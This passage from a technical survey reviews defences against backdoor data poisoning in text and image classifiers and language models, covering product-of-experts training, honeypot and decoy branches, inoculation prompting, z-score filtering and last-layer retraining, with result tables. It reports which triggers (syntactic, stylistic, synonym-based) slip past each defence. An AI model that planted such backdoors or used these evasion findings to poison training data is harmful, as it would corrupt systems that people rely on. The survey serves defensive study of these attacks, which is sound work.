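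Liu and colleagues tested DPoE with BERT-base, a fairly small pretrained language model, on three tasks. SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, OffensEval asks whether a tweet is offensive, and AG News sorts news items into four topics. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, or a particular syntactic structure into which the attacker paraphrased the text. The poison rate was 5% for words and sentences and 20% for syntax. A fourth attack mixed all three for a total of 20%. The table gives attack success rates, with R-Drop as the denoising technique:

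| Dataset, trigger | No defence | Trained on clean data | Plain product | DPoE with R-Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words | 97.8% | 11.2% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| SST-2, sentence | 99.8% | 21.9% | 18.2% | 12.6% |
| SST-2, syntax | 95.8% | 25.2% | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| SST-2, mixed | 96.8% | 20.6% | 28.4% | 12.7% |
| OffensEval, words | 99.8% | 7.1% | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| OffensEval, sentence | 100% | 6.1% | 15.4% | 6.1% |
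| OffensEval, syntax | 98.6% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| OffensEval, mixed | 98.9% | 4.9% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| AG News, words | 100% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| AG News, sentence | 100% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| AG News, syntax | 99.8% | 5.2% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| AG News, mixed | 99.9% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 10.1% |

The plain product accounts for most of the drop in attack success rate. Adding R-Drop brings the rates on SST-2 and OffensEval close to or below those of a model trained without poisoned data. On AG News, syntactic and mixed triggers still have some effect. The comparison includes four other defences, which mostly look for suspicious words or unusually stable predictions. Against syntactic triggers, the lowest success rate that any of them achieved was 50.5% on SST-2, 45.4% on OffensEval and 92.4% on AG News.

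Denoising helped clean accuracy most on AG News, where the plain product lowered it by 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points compared with no defence. Re-weighting reduced this loss to at most 1.6 points. On SST-2, the plain product lowered clean accuracy very little even without denoising. Denoising could also weaken the defence. On AG News, symmetric cross-entropy raised the success rate of the mixed attack from 9.7% to 19.3%. No technique was consistently best, and a real defender has to pick one before seeing any attack success rate, so they should expect somewhat worse results than the best in each case.

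The method also worked on Llama-2-7B, a much larger language model. On SST-2, attack success fell from between 92% and 100% to between 7.3% and 19.5%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.2 points. On OffensEval, attack success was 8.9% with word triggers, 6.3% with mixed triggers, and zero with sentence and syntactic triggers. Ordinary mistakes would normally produce a rate above zero, and clean accuracy in those last two cases was 2.7 and 3.5 points lower than without a defence. The model may have become too reluctant to predict the target label.

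### A mixture of weak models

One shallow model may not be able to learn a rare word and a writing style at the same time. Graf and colleagues, who include two of DPoE's developers, replace it with several trigger-only models in *Nested Product of Experts* (NPoE). A *gate*, a further small network, assigns weights $g^j$ to these models for each input:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\Big(\log r + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{k} g^j \log b^j\Big), \qquad \sum_j g^j = 1$$

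Here *r* is the main model's prediction and $b^j$ is the *j*th trigger-only model's prediction. The gate has to put most of its weight on the right weak model. Suppose that one of four weak models gives the target label a probability of 0.99 and the others give it 0.5. If the gate puts all its weight on the first, the main model's gradient is 0.01, as before. If it weights all four equally, the gradient is 0.24, about half of what ordinary training would give.

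To prepare the weak models, the defender inserts their own triggers into clean text and trains each model to recognise one type of trigger. This assumes more than DPoE does, because the defender must anticipate the type of trigger the attacker will use, though not the trigger itself.

Graf and colleagues reran DPoE with R-Drop for comparison. They used SST-2, OffensEval and TREC, a dataset of just under 6,000 questions in six categories, and added a stylistic trigger, for which the attacker rewrites text in a certain style. The attack success rates were:

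| Trigger | SST-2, DPoE | SST-2, NPoE | OffensEval, DPoE | OffensEval, NPoE | TREC, DPoE | TREC, NPoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 90.6% | 40.0% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 87.2% | 4.2% |
| Style | 85.1% | 61.3% | 82.7% | 0.6% | 58.1% | 28.8% |
| Words, sentence and syntax | 34.6% | 26.0% | 3.1% | 1.5% | 14.5% | 11.3% |
| All four | 53.7% | 44.7% | 51.1% | 43.6% | 85.2% | 10.8% |

NPoE did better than DPoE in every case. DPoE's figure for syntactic triggers on SST-2 was 90.6%, whereas the original experiments had given 23.0% with the same poison rate, language model and denoising technique. Graf and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two groups of researchers overlapped, so DPoE's success against syntactic triggers probably depends heavily on its settings, which makes the weaknesses of the pseudo-development set more serious.

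NPoE's results are uneven. On OffensEval, each of the four triggers had a success rate below 2% when used alone, but together they reached 43.6%. CUBE, a defence that clusters the model's internal representations and deletes suspicious examples, reduced that rate to 9.6% but failed on the other two datasets. Preparing the weak models was essential on TREC, where syntactic triggers succeeded 99.8% of the time without it, but on SST-2 it raised the success rate from 12.9% to 40.0%. Graf and colleagues suggest that what a model learns from one trigger may transfer poorly to another of the same type. They name the large number of settings as the method's main limitation and leave open whether different triggers need weak models of different sizes.

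### A honeypot in the lower layers

The weak model can also be part of the main network. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) froze RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and trained small classifiers on the outputs of its different layers, using SST-2 with 5% of the examples poisoned. Classifiers on the lowest layers soon fitted the poisoned examples but had a high loss on the clean ones, whether the trigger was the inserted word "bb" or a Biblical writing style. The lower layers evidently contained enough information to detect the trigger but not to judge the sentiment.

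Their defence attaches a *honeypot* to the first layer. It is a classifier with a single transformer layer, trained with the same generalized cross-entropy that Learning from Failure uses, so that it concentrates on easy examples. After one epoch of preparation, the rest of the network starts to train. Each example then gets the ratio

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_H(x),y)}{\overline{\text{CE}}(f_T(x),y)}$$

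where $f_H$ is the honeypot and the denominator is the average loss of the main classifier $f_T$ over the last 100 steps. Examples with a ratio below 0.1 have no influence on the main classifier. When its average loss is 0.69, equivalent to guessing between two labels, this excludes examples whose label has a probability above about 0.93 according to the honeypot. When the loss has fallen to 0.1, the cut-off is about 0.99.

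Unlike the product, this rule can reduce the gradient to exactly zero. The main classifier therefore cannot learn false labels from the poisoned examples that the honeypot catches, and no separate denoising step is needed.

With RoBERTa-base on SST-2, every attack succeeded 100% of the time without a defence. With the honeypot, the success rates were 6.6% for word triggers, 7.7% for sentences, 20.9% for style and 22.9% for syntax, and clean accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.0 points. The best earlier defence in the comparison, which limits the model's capacity and training time, left rates of 16.4%, 52.2%, 60.5% and 59.1%, in the same order. The comparison didn't include a model trained on clean data, so some of the roughly 20% that remains for style and syntax may be ordinary mistakes on paraphrased text.

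Tang and colleagues also tested attacks that used a trigger sentence and were designed to make it harder to learn. The attack succeeded 18.3% of the time when the attacker gave half of the triggered examples their correct labels, 10.2% when training used only part of the trigger, 7.6% with a lower poison rate, and 24.9% with all three combined. The correctly labelled examples, called cover samples, hinder the honeypot but also give the main classifier some evidence against the trigger.

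### A decoy branch for image networks

Honeypots for text start from a pretrained model whose features already distinguish poisoned from clean examples fairly well. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* argues that this is less true of image networks trained from scratch, whose features mix the two at first. Its method, Trapping and Removing (TR), adds a short branch of convolutional layers that runs alongside the main network from the input to the final classifier. In the first few epochs, this branch learned the backdoor better than the main network did, but it learned the real task less well. Without further intervention, the main network eventually learned the backdoor too.

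TR averages the predictions of the two branches instead of multiplying them:

$$P(x) = w_o P_o(x) + w_h P_h(x), \qquad w_o = \frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o)+E(P_h)}, \quad w_h = 1-w_o$$

where *o* stands for the original network, *h* for the decoy, and *E* for entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. The less certain branch gets *more* weight. The purpose is to give the main network a chance to learn clean images that the decoy has already picked up.

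For a poisoned image, this weighting works against the defence. With the probabilities from the film-review example, 0.99 from the decoy and 0.5 from the main network, the main network has a weight of 0.93 and its gradient has size 0.43, not much less than in ordinary training. The protection has to come from four additional losses. Two of them push the branches apart, one in their internal features and the other in their predictions. The third keeps the decoy's features close to what they were in the previous epoch, and the fourth keeps each branch away from the other's earlier features. Adding all four losses reduced the average success rate of five attacks on CIFAR-10 from 90.8% to 0.5%, but when any one loss was left out, at least one attack was not stopped.

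In broader tests with a ResNet-18 and a 10% poisoning rate, TR lowered the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 94.5% to 0.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. TR also did better than Tang and colleagues' honeypot in a test on fine-tuning a pretrained image network. With a white square as the trigger, the attack succeeded 0.01% of the time against TR and 8.8% against the honeypot.

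These figures measure only how often the network predicts the attacker's label. Because the losses reward disagreement between the branches, the main network can learn to give poisoned images a wrong label other than the attacker's. In one example, the decoy assigned a poisoned image to the target class, as intended, while the main network assigned it to another incorrect class with a probability of almost 1. A trigger could therefore cause errors even when the attack success rate is zero, so accuracy on triggered images would be more informative.

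Three adaptive attacks optimized their triggers to defeat the defence by slowing the learning of the poison, keeping the decoy from learning it, or making poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network. None succeeded more than 1.9% of the time once TR trained a new network. The paper's explanation is that such triggers work on the network used to design them but transfer poorly to one with a different random start. An attacker with more transferable triggers might therefore still succeed. The paper also lists optimized attacks with more complex meaning as a possible weakness for future work.

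### When the weak model learns too little or too much

All of these methods assume that the weak model learns the trigger but not the task. Complex triggers test the first half of the assumption. Changing the size of TR's decoy made no difference to its success against a simple trigger, but it mattered greatly for WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and for the Dynamic attack, whose trigger varies between images:

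| Decoy branch | BadNets | WaNet | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.0% | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| Two blocks (standard) | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Two blocks, no attention mechanism | 0.0% | 81.4% | 88.1% |
| Three blocks | 0.0% | 80.4% | 65.2% |

A smaller decoy cannot learn the trigger reliably, and a larger one becomes so confident that the entropy rule sends the poisoned images to the main network. The paper's discussion lists the standard size among the failures, which contradicts its table. The paper recommends starting with a standard decoy and adjusting it for new attacks, but a defender could not know that it needed adjusting without measuring the attack success rate. In pretrained vision transformers, the decoy's size hardly mattered against BadNets.

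Capacity is not the only factor, as results for stylistic triggers show. In experiments by Graf and colleagues on SST-2, stylistic attacks succeeded 85.1% of the time with DPoE and 86.4% with no defence. The honeypot also used only shallow features, but it reduced the success of a stylistic attack to 25.9% on the same dataset and language model, BERT-base. The comparison is not exact, because the poison rates and the rewriting differed, but it suggests that a shallow model can learn a style if training encourages it to. The honeypot's early start and preference for easy examples may be what DPoE lacks. Against word triggers, Tang and colleagues kept attack success below 10% with the honeypot at one of the first few layers, but success rose when they moved the honeypot to layers four to six, where the features of clean and poisoned text are less distinct.

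The second half of the assumption fails for easy clean examples. The honeypot's threshold controls how many of them the main classifier loses. On SST-2, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 worked well. At 0.05, too many poisoned examples reached the main classifier, and the attack succeeded 34.6% of the time. At 0.4, clean accuracy fell to 83.5%. At 0.8, it fell to 67.1%, and attack success rose again to 30.3%. The workable range was similar on a second dataset of film reviews, which is some reassurance for a defender who cannot tune the threshold.

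Clean accuracy can fall much more in some classes than the average suggests. TR's decoy eventually assigns nearly every image to the attacker's target class, so the clean images it is most likely to withhold from the main network are those that belong to that class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class fell from 90.8% with clean training data to 84.4% with TR and poisoned data, a much larger drop than in most other classes. On traffic signs, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 38.3% on one rare class and from 76.7% to 69.7% on another, although some rare classes improved and the average over nine of them barely changed.

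When the training data contains no poison, the weak model has only ordinary patterns to learn, which did little harm to accuracy in tests. Trained on clean data, DPoE with R-Drop scored 91.8% on SST-2, 85.1% on OffensEval and 94.4% on AG News, compared with 91.2%, 83.5% and 94.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weak model then absorbs other superficial features, which a robust model should not rely on anyway. If so, DPoE would also defend against natural shortcuts, but average accuracy on ordinary test data is not enough to confirm this.

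TR lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 from 91.2% to 90.4%. In the same comparison, Anti-Backdoor Learning reached 70.4%, because it always treats some of the data as poisoned. Li and colleagues, who introduced Anti-Backdoor Learning, had measured a loss of less than one point, so the larger loss here may partly reflect the choice of network and settings.

### Describing the trigger in words

When fine-tuning a large language model, a defender can try to describe the unwanted behaviour instead of relying on a weak model to discover the trigger. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction at test time. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always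 speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

This resembles a dataset with a perfect spurious correlation, since no training answer had one trait without the other. Only the instruction distinguished the two traits. It plays a similar role to the weak model in a product of experts. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient from that answer shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Tan and colleagues propose essentially this mechanism, without the arithmetic. To support it, they taught a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and the name Bob with Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them.

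They also tested a backdoor directly. Their dataset had 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the user's request and 6,000 examples of secure code without one. Training on insecure code can make a language model behave badly in unrelated conversations, and here it did so when the trigger was present. This effect was greatly reduced by an instruction that named the trigger, and also by one that told the model it was malicious only when the request contained "an unusual token". The second instruction required no knowledge of the exact trigger or of which examples were poisoned. Instructions that described the model as evil or unusual without mentioning a trigger worked much less well.

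The defender therefore still has to guess what kind of trigger to expect. An instruction about unusual tokens may not help against a writing-style trigger, which the experiment did not include. Half of the examples were poisoned, far more than in the main experiments of the other studies. The test measured whether bad behaviour spread to other conversations, not whether the model still wrote insecure code when the trigger was present.

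Inoculation also keeps everything in one set of weights and makes the behaviour depend on an instruction, whereas a product of experts, if all goes well, puts the trigger into a model that the defender deletes. In related experiments without a trigger, models inoculated against the broader effects of insecure code still behaved badly under certain instructions at test time, including "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training.

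## Filtering features that predict a label too well

The defences described so far train a network and infer the shortcut from what it learns. For text, it may be enough to count how often each word appears with each label. If every review containing "mb" has a negative label, a defender can discover this before training a network. A suitable test comes from research on *artefacts*, accidental patterns in language datasets that give away the label.

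### A test for single words

The strong assumption behind *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) is that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label by itself. Reviews containing "amazing" are mostly favourable, but a competent reader knows the word also occurs in sarcastic and negated sentences. Gardner and colleagues therefore regard every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious.

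Their null hypothesis is that a label is as common among examples containing the word as it should be overall. Call this expected share $p_0$. If the word occurs in *n* examples and a share $\hat{p}$ of them have the label, then

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The *z-score* is the number of standard errors between the observed and expected shares. In a task with two equally common labels, a word seen 1,000 times, always with the target label, scores

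$$\frac{1-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/1000}} \approx 31.6$$

A word seen 30 times, also always with the target label, scores only 5.5.

Testing thousands of words will produce some high scores by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their 1% significance level by the number of words, about 28,000, which puts the threshold at a z-score of about 5. In a balanced two-label task, a word that always has the same label must occur at least 25 times to reach that threshold. A word seen 100,000 times reaches it when only 50.8% of its examples have the same label. *CKBP v2* (2023), which applies the test to a dataset of commonsense knowledge, excludes words seen fewer than 20 times.

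A simple model of biased data collection connects the test to backdoors. Suppose that someone collecting examples rejects a share *r* of those in which a word appears with the "wrong" label. The other label's share among examples with that word is then

$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

At *r* = 0.1 this is 52.6%, and collecting more data in the same way does not bring it closer to 50%. At *r* = 1 it is 100%, because every counterexample is missing, as in a standard backdoor attack.

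### Listing candidates instead of labelling groups

Any word divides a dataset into groups, as the white square did, by whether an example contains it and which label the example has. Group DRO needs somebody to name the attribute that matters, whereas a defender can run the z-test on every word in the vocabulary to find those whose counterexamples are missing or unusually scarce. The defender still needs a list of candidate features that includes the trigger, but does not need to know which one it is.

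He and colleagues turned this into a filter called the *Z-defence*. It uses two kinds of feature. One is the individual word. The other is a path through a sentence's parse tree, from the root down to a word's part of speech, for instance through a noun phrase and an adjective phrase to an adverb. The paths are meant for syntactic triggers, which contain no fixed word. The defence has four steps:

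1. Calculate a z-score for each feature and label, with the label's share of the training set as $p_0$.
2. Flag features whose z-scores are extreme outliers, usually about 18 standard deviations or more from the mean score.
3. Delete the training examples that contain a flagged feature with the label it predicts.
4. Train normally on the remaining data.

The cut-off is 18 standard deviations of the z-scores themselves, which is not the same as a z-score of 18. If words had no relation to the labels, this standard deviation would be about 1, and a trigger in a balanced two-label task would need at least 18² = 324 examples to be flagged. The scores of real words vary more, so a trigger actually needs more examples than this.

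Deleting the poisoned examples avoids the main problem with reweighting, which is that the model needs counterexamples to learn to ignore the trigger. Once the poisoned examples are gone, the trigger is just an unfamiliar word to the model.

### Detection and retraining

He and colleagues tested the filter with BERT-base on SST-2, AG News, OLID (offensive tweets) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question). They poisoned 20% of each training set using rare words, a fixed sentence or a syntactic structure, the same types of trigger used to test DPoE. The token filter uses only words, while the combined filter uses parse-tree paths first and then words. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 95.9% of the time.

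| Dataset, trigger | Poison missed, token filter | Clean data deleted, token filter | Poison missed, combined | Clean data deleted, combined | Attack success after combined filter | Attack success, model trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| SST-2, sentence | 0.0% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 25.3% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| SST-2, syntax | 1.2% | 26.5% | 0.5% | 26.5% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
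| OLID, words | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.5% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| OLID, sentence | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 29.1% | 37.1% | 38.5% |
| OLID, syntax | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 24.1% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| AG News, words | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| AG News, sentence | 0.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 16.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| AG News, syntax | 25.9% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 32.1% | 99.5% | 4.1% |
| QNLI, words | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
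| QNLI, sentence | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| QNLI, syntax | 0.5% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 10.2% | 19.1% | 3.9% |

On SST-2, the token filter separated poisoned from clean data perfectly when the triggers were rare words. When the trigger was the sentence "I watched this movie", the filter caught all the poisoned examples but also deleted a quarter of the clean data, probably because the trigger's words are common in film reviews. On the other datasets, where the trigger sentence was "no cross, no crown", it deleted far less clean data.

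The combined filter deleted up to 37.6% of the clean data, but average clean accuracy over the three attacks changed by at most 0.3 points on each dataset. This suggests that the filter does little harm in ordinary use, although average accuracy could stay almost the same even if the filter had removed most of a small group.

The failure on AG News shows how few poisoned examples a filter has to miss for an attack to succeed. The combined filter caught 92.8% of the syntactic poison, but about 1,550 poisoned articles remained, between 2% and 3% of the filtered data, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Even fewer were enough with a sentence trigger on SST-2, where the parse-tree filter used alone caught 99.5% of the poison and missed about 67 examples, and the attack succeeded every time.

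### Poison rates, thresholds and models

He and colleagues also varied the poison rate, using syntactic triggers and the token filter. The numbers of missed examples below are calculated from their error rates.

| Poison rate | SST-2, poison missed | SST-2, attack success | QNLI, poison missed | QNLI, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 115 examples | 38.2% | 4 examples | 4.4% |
| 5% | 24 examples | 20.8% | 35 examples | 5.3% |
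| 10% | 34 examples | 23.9% | 50 examples | 7.2% |
| 20% | 162 examples | 37.3% | 100 examples | 19.6% |

The number of missed examples predicts the attack's success much better than the original poison rate does. The published error rates at 5% and 10% are identical for the two datasets, so one pair may be a copying mistake. Two other defences, which search a network's internal representations for poisoned examples, missed at least 71.8% of them on QNLI at poison rates of 1% and 5%. Counting has an advantage here because it does not depend on whether a network has learned the trigger.

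The effect of the remaining poison depends on the network. The combined filter left about 100 poisoned QNLI examples. The attack then succeeded 19.1% of the time with BERT-base but 60.3% of the time with RoBERTa-base.

Raising the threshold removes fewer clean examples but misses more poison. In tests with syntactic triggers on SST-2 and QNLI, both error rates levelled off above 18 standard deviations. He and colleagues regard this as an advantage over defences that need known poison for tuning. However, they chose 18 by looking at poisoned data in preliminary experiments, so these tests provide little evidence about whether it suits an unfamiliar attack.

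### Words that should predict the label

A z-score measures how well a word predicts a label, but not whether the word is relevant to the task. This makes no difference if, as Gardner and colleagues assume, no word should predict a label by itself. That assumption is plausible for sentiment, but less so for sorting news by topic, where "goalkeeper" is good evidence that an article is about sport. This is a simple form of Khaddaj and colleagues' indistinguishability argument, because the counts alone cannot show who or what caused a correlation.

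A trigger is therefore hard to detect if it is a word that already predicts the target label. If a word occurs 1,000 times and 90% of its examples have that label, its z-score is 25.3 in a balanced task. Adding 100 poisoned examples raises the score only to 27.1, so any threshold that flags the word after poisoning would probably have flagged it before.

Flagging a legitimate word can also do damage. If the filter deletes only the examples with the label that the word predicts, it removes 900 of the original 1,000 and leaves 100 that all have the opposite label. The word then perfectly predicts the wrong label. Deleting all 1,000 avoids this but leaves the model no training examples that contain the word. Partly for this reason, Gardner and colleagues find it unsatisfying to discard a whole example because of one biased feature.

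They also analyse an alternative to filtering, in which people make small edits to existing examples and label the results by hand. If certain independence assumptions hold, the correlation disappears when edits change the label half the time. In principle, this could create counterexamples to an unknown trigger, if the editors leave the trigger in place. Nobody appears to have tried it against a backdoor. Relabelling the original examples by hand would be simpler against a dirty-label attack, but it would not help against a clean-label attack, where the labels are already correct and edits could still create counterexamples.

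*BITE* (Yan, Gupta and Ren, 2022) proposes a defence, DeBITE, that deletes every word whose z-score for any label is above 3 but keeps the examples. In tests on a smaller version of SST-2, with clean-label attacks at a 5% poison rate, DeBITE reduced attack success from 31.5% to 27.9% for a stylistic trigger, from 49.9% to 33.9% for a syntactic one, and from 66.2% to 56.7% for the paper's own attack, which uses many ordinary words as triggers. Clean accuracy fell by no more than a point. DeBITE did better than the five other defences against two of the three attacks, but it left most of the backdoor's effect in place each time. It is also less suited to dirty-label attacks, because deleting a trigger such as "mb" from a favourable review does not correct the review's negative label.

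### Triggers that are not on the list

A defender who counts the wrong features can miss even a simple trigger. When He and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent words instead of single words, rare-word triggers succeeded 100% of the time on SST-2 and QNLI. The attack inserts these words at random positions, so they presumably had different neighbours in each example and no pair was common enough to stand out. Counting single words kept attack success below 10% in every case, whether the trigger words were rare or common.

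Later tests used triggers that have no fixed word or phrase. One attack learns to replace words with synonyms. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested the Z-defence against this attack and against the one from *BITE*, again with 20% poison:

| Dataset | Synonyms, no defence | Synonyms, Z-defence | Synonyms, clean model | Many words, no defence | Many words, Z-defence | Many words, clean model |
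|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 21.5% | 81.5% | 51.9% | 41.4% |
| OLID | 94.2% | 94.4% | 50.3% | 90.7% | 63.1% | 30.7% |
| AG News | 99.4% | 98.9% | 1.4% | 56.1% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| QNLI | 99.2% | 98.5% | 14.0% | 96.2% | 49.8% | 35.2% |

The filter had almost no effect on synonym triggers. Arora and colleagues think this is because it relies on lexical and syntactic features, which still look normal after subtle substitutions. The filter worked better when many ordinary words acted as triggers, because that attack deliberately strengthens each word's correlation with the target label.

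*SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the developers of the Z-defence, also found that the filter was weak against synonyms. It missed 81.5% of the synonym-based poison on SST-2 and between 24.3% and 45.7% on the other three datasets. Their newer method again trains a network. It flags the 1% of examples that the network fits most confidently, then repeatedly adds their nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. This reduced the success of synonym triggers to 29.4% on SST-2, 20.1% on AG News and 15.6% on QNLI, but only to 76.9% on OLID. The method needs no list of candidate words, but it assumes that the easiest examples are poisoned and that the rest of the poison lies near them.

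He et al. expected that new attacks would require new features, and suggested adding them to the Z-defence as needed. But testing more features requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which makes triggers harder to detect. Combinations of words make this problem much worse, since a vocabulary of 28,000 words contains about 392 million unordered pairs, most of which would occur too rarely to test. Images have no natural vocabulary, so a defender would first have to choose which patterns to count.

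The Z-defence can miss rare triggers even when they are on the list. A word that occurs 100 times in a balanced task, always with the target label, has a z-score of 10, which is far above Gardner and colleagues' threshold but below the minimum of 18 that the Z-defence would require. Lowering the cut-off would catch this trigger but would also flag many more legitimate words.

Outside classification, there may be no label to correlate a word with. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instead compared word frequencies in language models' fine-tuning data with those in a reference dataset. This stopped a standard poisoning attack but failed against one that conveyed a hidden preference through ordinary-looking answers.

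## Retraining only the last layer

A defender who receives a finished model can only change its weights. One method from research on shortcuts replaces only the last layer, which takes little compute. Whether this removes a backdoor depends on how the network represents the trigger just before that layer.

### Deep feature reweighting

The layers before a classifier's last layer act as a *feature extractor*, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features. The last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of these features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that ordinary training usually produces good features for both the bird and the background, and that the errors come from the last layer's weights.

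Their method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), starts from a network trained with ERM. It freezes the feature extractor and trains a new last layer from scratch on a small *reweighting set* in which all groups are equally common. There, the background does not predict the label, so relying on it raises the loss. Because the reweighting set is small compared with the number of features, the researchers add an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights and pushes unhelpful ones to exactly zero. Its strength is the only setting to tune.

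To check that the bird features exist before any retraining, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of test images with plain grey. A network trained on ordinary Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When every training image had a matching background, accuracy was 38.4% on the original images and 94% on the grey ones. These networks started from ImageNet weights, which may already have contained features for birds. However, small networks trained from scratch gave similar results on images with an easy digit at the top and a harder picture below. The exception was a dataset where the digit predicted the label perfectly and the harder picture showed a car or a truck, for which a new last layer could not recover the harder feature well.

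On the usual benchmarks, DFR raised worst-group accuracy to about the level of group DRO, although it needed group labels only for the validation set:

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy fell by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA.

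A new last layer can only reweight the features that the feature extractor supplies. On images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, an ImageNet network chose the class suggested by the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their normal texture raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

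A backdoored network should have good features for the real task, since its clean accuracy is high. But DFR also relies on counterexamples to the shortcut in its reweighting set, such as waterbirds on land. A defender's clean set has no such counterexamples because it contains no triggered images.

### An example with two features

A small calculation shows why clean data may still be enough. Suppose that the last layer receives a bird feature *b*, which is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and a trigger feature *t*, which is 1 when there is a white square and 0 otherwise. Its score for "waterbird" is

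$$z = w_b\,b + w_t\,t$$

With weights of 3 and 8, a landbird with a square scores −3 + 8 = 5, so the network assigns a 99.3% probability to it being a waterbird.

On clean images *t* is always zero, and the loss does not depend on $w_t$. If training also includes an ℓ2 penalty of strength λ, each step with learning rate η changes this weight only through the penalty:

$$w_t \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t$$

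With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, a thousand steps reduce $w_t$ from 8 to 7.96, and the backdoor works as well as before. A new last layer that starts with $w_t$ at zero leaves it there. If $w_b$ returns to 3, the landbird with a square scores −3 and the probability of "waterbird" is 4.7%. (Training to full convergence would give $w_t = 0$ from any starting point, but fine-tuning rarely runs for that long.)

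The new layer learns to ignore the square without any counterexamples in the retraining data. Giving weight to the trigger feature doesn't improve the layer's predictions on that data, and the penalty discourages weights that don't help.

This fails if the trigger also changes the bird feature. If a white square raises *b* by *k*, a landbird with a square scores 3(*k* − 1) under the new weights. At *k* = 0.5, the probability of "waterbird" is 18%, and at *k* = 2 it is 95%, although the trigger feature itself has no weight. A negative $w_t$ could cancel the effect, but retraining on clean images does not push $w_t$ in that direction. In the traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, the trigger still reduced accuracy even after they had retrained the last three layers from scratch.

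### A close test in federated learning

Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, tested a procedure very similar to DFR on backdoored networks. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, 100 users trained a shared model, and one of them put a trigger on half of their own images, which made up 0.55% of all the training data. After training, each user re-initialized the last layer and retrained it on their own images, with the rest of the network frozen. Unlike DFR, this involved no group balancing. The researchers also tried tuning the last layer from its old weights. Attack success rates were:

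| Network, trigger | Before | Last layer tuned from old weights | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BadNets | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-18, Blend | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Small convolutional network, BadNets | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% |
| Small convolutional network, Blend | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% |

The old weights preserved the backdoor, as in the two-feature example. Retraining the last layer weakened it without lowering clean accuracy, but in the larger network the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. Overlap between the trigger and the target class could explain this, although the experiment did not measure that overlap.

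In a related method, users share the feature extractor but always keep their own last layers. This kept the success rate of the Blend attack below 20% and that of three other attacks below 10%. A plot of the shared features showed most triggered images in one cluster, so the extractor had learned the trigger. Users with clean data presumably never trained their last layers to connect that cluster with the target label.

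These results may overstate how well retraining the last layer defends against backdoors. The study mostly gave each user an uneven mix of classes, so a user's new last layer may rarely predict the target class simply because that user has few examples of it. This effect would not help a defender with one clean, balanced dataset.

### Tangled features at low poison rates

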